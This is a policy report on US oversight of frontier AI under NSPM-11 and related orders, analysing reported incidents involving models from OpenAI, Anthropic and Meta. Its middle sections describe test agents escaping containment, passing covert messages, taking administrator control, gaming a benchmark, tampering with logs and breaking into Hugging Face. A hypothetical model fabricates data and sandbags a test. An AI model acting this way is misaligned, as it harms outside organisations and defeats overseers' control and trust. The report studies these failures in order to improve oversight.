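The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum and rescinded its "associated guidance". Trump addressed it to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary.

The table shows the main tasks in the public text. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain others.

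| Body | Main tasks | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Help willing companies protect their models from theft and copying, with Defense, Energy and the intelligence director | 3 October |
| NSA | Write standard methods for testing AI in national security work, with the intelligence director | 3 October |
| Department of Defense | Update its rules on autonomous weapons | 3 September |
| Department of Defense | Speed up purchases of advanced models from several suppliers | 3 October |
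| Department of Energy | Help plan high-security computing centers and a test range for AI | 3 September |
| Department of Energy | Develop AI for national security missions through its Genesis Mission | None |
| Director of National Intelligence | Give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI | None |
| Director of National Intelligence | Create AI training for national security staff, with Defense | 3 October |

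The NSA's help for companies could include sharing threat intelligence, vetting employees and joint attacks on a company's AI systems to find weaknesses. A company working this closely with the agency might well report an alarming test result, but the memorandum does not require it. The public text also does not assign the Energy Department to judge weapons-related findings, although its laboratories have expertise in the subject.

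Trump set a standard for the AI that the government uses in national security work. These systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where steerable means that people can shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they give it. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Defense and the intelligence agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

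### Intelligence or civilian control

The NSA has a strong claim to the cyber work. Horizon describes the NSA's technical cyber staff as among the deepest in government. To judge whether a model is dangerous, testers need to know what skilled attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. The NSA can test a model against classified techniques without revealing them to the developer. CAISI can now support classified testing too, but its budget is small.

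OpenAI wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. Horizon reports that the company and others publicly pushed to preserve CAISI's role and make it more central. OpenAI had a practical interest in this because it already had a testing agreement with CAISI. Shortly before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made the related argument that CAISI's voluntary tests already served the public, so the government did not need coercive powers that officials could use to extract political concessions.

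The NSA also has a possible conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, so it may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and use it, while others exposed to the flaw need it fixed. Foreign customers might also hesitate to buy a model that an American spy agency had examined for a month. CAISI has neither problem, but if the administration did stop it from publishing its assessments, it has lacked one of the main advantages of a civilian tester since June.

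Liu objects that if one agency both sets a standard and decides who meets it, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch its mistakes. This applies whichever agency does the work. She would leave the decision with cleared federal agencies but have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Both are federally funded research centers that already do classified work and take no money from the developers they would assess. Adding an assessor would take time, and the 30-day period is short.

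The choice of agency also affects which dangers get tested. The NSA's task under the order is limited to hacking, while CAISI's staff also work on biological and chemical risks and have shown an interest in misaligned behavior. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. If the NSA replaces CAISI, some of CAISI's other subjects may have no evaluator. Biden's memorandum avoided this by dividing the tests between the two agencies, and there's no obvious reason they couldn't share the work that way again.

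### If a model crosses the cyber benchmark

If a developer finds that its unreleased model can write a working attack on water-treatment software in an afternoon, it cannot be sure whether the model is a covered frontier model, because the threshold is classified. The government may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that has been through the process before may have a rough idea, but other companies have to ask.

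The order does not specify which office a company should ask, though the unpublished framework presumably does. A company that was not at the August briefing might call CAISI, which it would know from public announcements. CAISI would then have to involve the NSA, because only the NSA director can make the determination.

If the director decides that the model is covered, the company can give the government up to 30 days with it. The company and the government then choose partners for early access, probably including the maker of the water-treatment software and some large utilities. CISA could help smaller utilities get access, and the developer could send the flaws to Gold Eagle so that engineers can confirm them and prioritize repairs. The company can then release the model, and the order gives the NSA no way to stop the release even if the agency still thinks the model is too dangerous.

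The company can also decline at any point. If it never asks, the government may not learn that the model exists, and the order imposes no duty to report and no penalty. A company that asks, gets the designation and then refuses access is in a weaker position, because officials now know what the model can do. Commerce could send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, or the White House could make a request like the one it made to OpenAI. This gives a cautious company a reason not to ask, though a weaker one if it expects others to find the problem after release, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

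The developer learns of an incident or dangerous capability first and has no legal duty to tell anyone. The NSA can judge the evidence if the developer shares the model. Commerce may be able to force the developer to cut off foreign users, if the courts accept its use of export law.

### If a model deceives its developer

Suppose the company's next model is no better at hacking than models already on sale. The company tests it as a medical research assistant, and reviewers find that it invented patient results. Its reasoning records include a plan to keep the invented numbers close to the real averages so that nobody would check them.

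If the company asked whether this was a covered frontier model, the NSA director would have to answer no, because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. The company then could not offer the model for the 30-day review or choose trusted partners. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, and a software maker cannot patch another company's dishonest model. The attorney general's task under the order concerns illegal access to computers, and the model has not broken into any. CISA's directives would not apply to a model that no federal agency uses.

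The company could still call CAISI under its voluntary testing agreement. CAISI might examine the model and give good advice, but the order gives it no task in such a case, and nobody would have to act on its findings.

NSPM-11 would help only if the military or an intelligence agency wanted the model. A system that secretly invents data is hard to call steerable, so the Defense Department would have good grounds to reject it. If the department were already using the model, the rule on modifications would probably require the company to get approval before retraining it, and so to tell the department something about the problem. These protections would not extend to a hospital using the same model.

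The order covers only hacking, which could also weaken the cyber review. A deceptive model might do badly on the benchmark on purpose and stay below the threshold, and the order does not require the company to tell the NSA about the deception.

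## AI agents that broke into outside organizations

Executive Order 14409 covers models that a company plans to release. Five weeks after Trump signed it, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own network escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking, so the order's 30-day review would not have applied to it.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test, though no person had told them to attack it. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first known case in which an AI system chose a target and carried out a complete attack against its developer's intentions. The break-in was an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI.

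### From the first probing to the attack

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to tasks that its agents had no way to finish. On 8 May it mistakenly gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that required online files, although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get online through the internal service that supplied its software packages. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a different file, left a note in that service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in separate tests found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board.

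On 13 May an agent searched Hugging Face for the missing file, using a customer's access token that someone had left exposed online. OpenAI disclosed this search in August. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had also taken over two users' accounts and, from 13 May, sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the activity looked like an attempt to map the network for weaknesses, but they saw no sign that it had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about his findings.

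By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around then, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but testing continued.

In late June, agents took administrator control of the package service while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on software. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were passing messages through the service, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage. On 5 July responders discovered how much control the agents had gained, took the service offline and revoked their credentials. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

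OpenAI missed some of these warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight, because responders already knew that agents were cooperating in a way nobody had planned. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realize how significant this was.

On 8 July the agents built a new message board and used another previously unknown flaw to get back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's own software. They ran programs on its servers, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to an account in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI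 Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

### When each company found out

Hugging Face was the first to discover the intrusion, when its AI-assisted monitoring flagged it. Its staff closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. The public learned of the break-in on 16 July from the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure described an autonomous AI system that had left a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not know which model was responsible or who was running it.

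On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it did not yet know that its own agents had carried it out.

Reports differ on the day OpenAI noticed the escape. OpenAI gives 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its test systems. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites two people familiar with the investigation, who said staff spotted signs of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Covino and colleagues also give 18 or 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

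The date on which OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in is less disputed. OpenAI says that on 19 July it could see agents misbehaving but had no indication that they had attacked anyone outside. On 20 July its responders searched files the agents had stored in an outside account and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response when OpenAI warned it, so the two companies were probably investigating the same break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. By OpenAI's dates, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert.

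In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. The technology chief of the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed to Axios that the agents had hacked one of its customers (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Modal said the agents had not compromised its platform itself.

### What the federal agencies did

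Hugging Face said it had reported the break-in to "law enforcement agencies" but did not name them. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the FBI declined to comment.

There is no known public record of CISA or CAISI acting on the attack itself. Under the 2016 directive on cyber incidents, the FBI should have alerted CISA, and CISA could then have offered help. In its July announcement and updates, OpenAI named the security company CrowdStrike and two research organizations as outside advisers, but no US agency. OpenAI and the agencies may have been in contact privately. CAISI staff had contacts at OpenAI through a testing agreement.

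OpenAI had no federal duty to report the episode. Under the CIRCIA rule, it might have to report such an episode as the victim, because its agents took administrator control of its own systems. Anthropic's own network, by contrast, was intact when the Chinese group misused Claude. It is unclear whether the rule will cover an intrusion by software that the victim was running itself.

The White House was dealing with OpenAI over model releases at the time. Sam Altman was in Washington that week to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. The attack probably came up, but there is no known public account of what officials asked him.

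The administration also approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. The approval was not necessarily a mistake, because the agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. But the government was reviewing a product, and no agency was responsible for checking how OpenAI contained its models during testing. Covino and colleagues want the order's voluntary framework to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

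Hugging Face needed a model that could analyze the attack, and the government might have helped it get one. Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted defenders only after the two companies had connected. Trump's order tells CISA to help some infrastructure operators get advanced models, and it would be sensible to include companies under attack.

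Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, reacted on 23 July by publicly warning companies not to sell software to the government if they can't quickly fix known flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says*. In October, CISA and the NSA led work on voluntary guidance for developers about securing test environments, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

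### Why criminal law fits poorly

Hugging Face called the FBI to report an ordinary crime, a break-in by an unknown intruder. The criminal case probably weakened once OpenAI identified itself.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who access computers without authorization. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes the Justice Department's standard that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI knew on 11 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face. Even the law's provision on reckless damage requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally.

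Leonard Bailey, who once ran the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a charge under current law. He also doubted that Congress could easily fix this, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing at the end of September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. The comparison is fair because, as the Center for AI Safety notes, the agents' recorded reasoning suggests that some of them recognized they were going beyond the test and carried on. In a human hacker's messages, that would be strong evidence of guilt. But prosecutors cannot charge a model, and they would have to show that a person or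 the company had the necessary knowledge.

Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody had charged OpenAI and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which he called another experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much further than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant to access the computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. Morris deliberately put his program on the internet, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off it, so his case is a weaker precedent for prosecuting OpenAI than it first appears.

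Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a better case for holding OpenAI responsible. He told The Korea Times that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that the model had followed its prompt. OpenAI did tell its models to look for complex attacks, but it meant attacks on targets inside the test, so this is more an argument about carelessness than intent.

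Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in cybersecurity and AI, argued to CyberScoop that a developer can plead ignorance only the first time. After several incidents, he said, it would be hard to call another one anything but knowing. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal system by early July, which strengthens his argument. A court might still decide that knowing an accident could happen again is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in.

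Hugging Face has said it does not believe OpenAI had any "malicious intent", but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that such attacks "need to stay illegal" (*CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*). Civil liability may be a better route. According to the Center for AI Safety, The Economist has discussed treating developers like the owners of dangerous animals, who often have to pay for harm they did not intend.

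The weak criminal case affects the response as well as the punishment. The FBI's main skill is working out who carried out an attack, and in this case everyone knew that within ten days. It was still unclear why the agents did it and whether other agents would do the same. The FBI can force a company to hand over evidence on those questions only while it is investigating a suspected crime.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

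The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law and does not need to prove a hacker's state of mind. Some experts CyberScoop interviewed thought the FTC could treat unauthorized hacking by a company's agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. It can also demand documents from a company without suspecting a crime, which may be the most useful power any federal body has for investigating a control incident. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offense unless the company has broken an existing rule or order.

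An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not been part of the federal arrangements for AI incidents, and its staff would need help from CAISI or outside experts to judge why a model misbehaved.

Within days, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Lieu said the government also needed clear authority to shut down a rogue model, which implies that it didn't have that authority in July.

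On 31 July the two leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI seemed not to have noticed at the time. They also raised the problem, which Hugging Face had faced, that safeguards against misuse can keep defenders from using the same models. The letter set no deadline.

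Other members wrote to Altman and Dario Amodei about the breaches by their companies' models. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas and make executives testify in public, but it can't help a victim or order a company to switch off a model.

### Who investigated the cause

The detailed public explanations came from OpenAI and from researchers it invited in. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, according to Fortune (2026). The company's lawyers brought in CrowdStrike to help with the response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a separate 91-page analysis, was published the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do,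 and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

They found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed environment, had used the unauthorized message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs, according to Greenblatt (2026). These findings help explain why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face, which OpenAI needs to know before it can train the next model differently. A conventional security investigator would have concentrated on how they got in.

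The researchers depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. That period was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune and Greenblatt, but 26 June to 13 July according to Redwood's web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues. Neither includes May, when the agents first probed Hugging Face. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about what they saw but doesn't cover the months they did not examine.

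METR has since asked companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It says outsiders need to be able to run the models and analyze their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had by then documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

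CAISI looks like the natural federal body for this work, but its testing is voluntary, so OpenAI could have set the same limits for CAISI that it set for METR and Redwood.

### Breaches by Anthropic, Meta and Google models

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organizations. CBS News reported that the company blamed "a misunderstanding" with an evaluation partner that had left the model with internet access. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

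Meta then found that its models had also reached the internet from supposedly closed environments and hacked companies. CyberScoop lists Google among the companies whose models have carried out such hacks, but that mention is limited evidence. The table compares these cases with three of OpenAI's.

| Developer | What its models did | Who discovered it | US authority told, if known |
|---|---|---|---|
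| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | FBI, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages | Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group | None known |
| OpenAI | Targeted a dormant German wiki | Unclear; some OpenAI staff reportedly knew weeks before the press did | None known |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organizations | Anthropic, in a later review | None known |
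| Meta | Broke into companies | Meta, in a later review | None known |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

The only publicly known report to a US authority came from a victim. Federal officials may have heard in private, and the FBI seldom comments on its investigations, so "none known" does not mean that the companies told nobody.

Anthropic and Meta found their cases by reviewing old tests. The affected organizations may not have noticed an intrusion, or may have taken it for an ordinary hacker. Without a reporting requirement for developers, the government learns about such cases only if the developer looks, finds something and decides to tell someone.

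The German wiki case shows how the last step can fail. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say when it learned of the attack. In the RubyGems case, two people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that OpenAI staff realized their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity.

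Government testers can also lose control of agents. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its cyber tests had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to the Center for AI Safety. If that happened during a CAISI test, the operator that lost control would be a federal agency, which would be a poor choice to lead the investigation.

### Agents on government websites

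On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used federal websites in unexpected ways. The agents had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen nonpublic information or changed anything.

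Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

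Former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions into government systems (DiMolfetta 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). One security executive told Nextgov/FCW that there was a seven in ten chance of a federal incident comparable to the Hugging Face attack (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thought such an incident could start with an authorized security test in which an agent strayed into a neighboring system. The September events were much milder than the incident they described.

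CISA is responsible for coordinating the protection of networks at the SEC, the Census Bureau and the Education Department because all three are civilian agencies. Its directives bind them but not the states.

On 30 November, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which people deliberately used AI agent tools to attack federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

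OpenAI's agents are harder for CISA to deal with. Much of what they did was reading public pages, which is not an intrusion even if it breaks a site's terms of use. An agency may not have to report a crude attempt that failed. The Education Department could therefore have followed every rule without telling CISA anything. CISA could order the department to strengthen its website, but could not order OpenAI to keep its agents away.

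Hugging Face was the first to learn of the July attack, and outside researchers found part of the September activity. OpenAI did not have to tell any federal agency about either, and Covino and colleagues think the July attack probably fell below state reporting thresholds. CISA could judge the effects on computers, but only OpenAI had the records that explained the agents' behavior, and it chose who could see them.

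The FBI and the FTC could each compel some evidence within its legal authority. No agency had clear power to make OpenAI stop using the model. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received might have kept OpenAI's foreign employees from using the model, but Americans could have kept testing it. OpenAI itself shut down the prototype on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended.

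## A finding that a model could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons

OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by the time the FBI heard about them. A warning that a model could help make weapons usually comes earlier, from tests the developer runs before selling the model. Anthropic published one such finding on 22 September 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

### What Anthropic found

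Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns the ability to help make existing weapons, such as a known nerve agent. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, such as a virus altered to escape existing vaccines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Opus 5.5, says the company was treating the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 mainly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below the CB-2 threshold. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on the earlier models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

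This judgment is harder for an outsider to check than a test of hacking skill, where an attack on a practice network either works or fails. The research group MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialized expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. The reviewers noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labor. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. A federal agency that doubted Anthropic's conclusion would therefore have to either recruit its own biologists and repeat much of the work or accept the company's records.

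Outside organizations tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as examples, so CAISI may also have tested it.

If Anthropic's next model crossed CB-2, no known federal law would require the company to tell the government. The reporting law for infrastructure companies covers incidents on computer systems, and the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models, so officials would probably see the model before the public did, but that promise doesn't bind other developers.

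### The Energy Department and nuclear information

The government is better organized to respond to a finding about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and oversees the three weapons laboratories. Scientists at those laboratories can tell whether a model has described a workable bomb, which its developer generally cannot do because the information needed to check is secret.

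The department has a legal claim on such information under the Atomic Energy Act, as well as the knowledge to judge it. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, and the government has argued that it covers ideas that private citizens work out on their own. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

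If Claude produced an accurate weapon design, the government would probably call the text Restricted Data. It is unclear whether the model's weights would also count, since they are numbers from which a user might or might not be able to extract the design. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation of the act, so the government could try to block a developer from offering a model that gives out such designs. Unlike an export-control letter, an injunction could directly cover American customers. However, it would be slow and uncertain, and the *Progressive* case shows that it helps little once the information is public.

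The Biden administration tried to add routine testing to these powers. In NSM-25, its 2024 memorandum on AI, the White House told Energy to develop, mainly through the NNSA, a way to test models quickly for nuclear risk. The main tasks were:

- build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data;
- create automated tests, and tools that let human experts question a model directly;
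- work out how to move companies' models to these facilities quickly and securely;
- complete the first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

The NNSA was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve their performance. Someone who stole a model could make the same modifications, so testing only the commercial version could miss dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy also had to report to the president at least once a year and recommend any corrective action, including steps to protect Restricted Data.

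The first of these deadlines fell in February 2025, after President Trump took office, and the first report was due that July. The public text of NSPM-11, which replaced the memorandum in June 2026, contains no such testing duty. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

The Department of Energy still has the people and some of the working relationships with AI companies. Anthropic has worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 on whether Claude reveals sensitive nuclear information, and the two later developed a classifier to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how AI could help people with biology lab work. According to Horizon, the department's laboratories were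 also the first places to host frontier models in classified settings.

### Why responsibility for biology is divided

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Pathogens occur in nature, scientists publish most of what they learn about them, and thousands of hospitals and universities need that knowledge. Congress has therefore mainly regulated dangerous materials and the people who handle them. A laboratory must register with the government before it works with certain pathogens, and making a biological weapon is a federal crime. A developer that trains a model on published papers has no pathogens to register and has not made a weapon.

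The responsibility for biological risk is spread across at least six bodies.

| Body | Its part in biological risk | Its limit when the warning concerns a model |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates people suspected of making or planning to use a biological weapon | Needs a suspected crime |
| Health and Human Services | Leads the public health response to an outbreak; helps regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens | No authority over AI developers |
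| Homeland Security | Assesses threats; was to help interpret AI test results under NSM-25 | The instruction lapsed in June 2026 |
| Defense | Protects troops and researches defenses against biological weapons | No authority over a developer with no defense contract |
| Energy | Has biologists and classified facilities; was to run a pilot project for classified tests | The instruction lapsed in June 2026 |
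| CAISI | Tests models for biological and chemical risks with developers' consent | Can only advise |

Even Biden did not put one department in charge. In NSM-25, the White House told Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to write a joint plan for classified tests of chemical and biological risk, in consultation with Defense and others. Homeland Security would advise on which tests were feasible and what the results meant. Health and Human Services, which would treat the victims of an attack, had a smaller role, mainly helping to use computing and AI for biosafety, for instance by developing tools to screen synthetic DNA orders.

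The Department of Health and Human Services has since become even less prominent. Biden addressed his memorandum to its secretary and to the director of the White House pandemic office. The White House addressed NSPM-11 to neither, although it included Energy, Homeland Security and the FBI. The health department can still respond to an outbreak under its own laws, but the administration's main document on AI and national security gives no public assignment to the officials who would have to find vaccines and hospital beds.

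The omission matters because a biological finding is harder to fix than a software flaw. Software companies could use Mythos Preview to repair their own products, but vaccine makers cannot produce a new vaccine overnight, and no one can develop vaccines in advance against every virus someone might design. Protection therefore depends much more on restricting the model or filtering its answers.

The FBI's role is clearer once a person appears to be misusing a model. On 10 September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The scientists may have had an innocent purpose, since vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same experiments. The FBI could investigate their purpose using account records, interviews and, if it had enough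 evidence, a search of the laboratory. If a test shows only that Opus 5.5 could help a hypothetical scientist, the FBI has no suspect and can interview only Anthropic's staff.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The government brings these experts together mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the AI Safety Institute formed it on 20 November 2024, four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25. Its subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, as well as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

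The institute chaired the taskforce from the start, and CAISI has continued to chair it. The first members were the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency in Health and Human Services. The members agreed to design tests and assess risks together, and to try to break through models' safeguards.

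One of the ten was Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which is not a weapons laboratory. The taskforce's job is research, which takes time. Nathan Hodas, one of PNNL's representatives, said the taskforce would explore the strengths and weaknesses of new AI to inform decisions about safeguards (PNNL, 2024).

According to NIST, participants came from more than ten agencies by May 2026, but it has not published a full list. Its March 2026 slides list the same members as in 2024 (NIST, 2026). The FBI is not among them, although it could have joined since.

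The slides list three goals for the taskforce: to organize testing across the government, to use each agency's expertise in evaluations, and to distribute the findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". They do not list emergency response. NIST does not describe a round-the-clock contact, a deadline for passing on an alarming result, or a member who decides how the government should respond to one.

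The goal of distributing findings comes closest to a warning system. If a taskforce test showed that a model could help design a new pathogen, CAISI would be expected to tell its partners, and Homeland Security or Defense might then act within its own powers. NIH, which funds and carries out medical research, could tell its parent department but does not run the federal response to outbreaks.

CAISI's other partners on biology include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and RAND. NIST says its agreements with developers also let CAISI share test results with them confidentially and try to break their safeguards without violating their terms of service. The confidentiality makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means a hospital could not rely on CAISI to tell it about a problem.

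Trump's rescission of NSM-25 weakens the basis for the taskforce, because NIST had presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum's approach. Commerce can probably still continue it, since agencies can cooperate voluntarily.

### The 2025 suggestion to move the testing

Horizon reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested in mid-2025 that Energy, Defense and the intelligence agencies could evaluate AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CAISI's future was uncertain at the time.

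There is a good case for the Department of Energy in particular, because it employs far more scientists than CAISI and an evaluator at one of its weapons laboratories could test a model against secret information without first arranging another agency's help.

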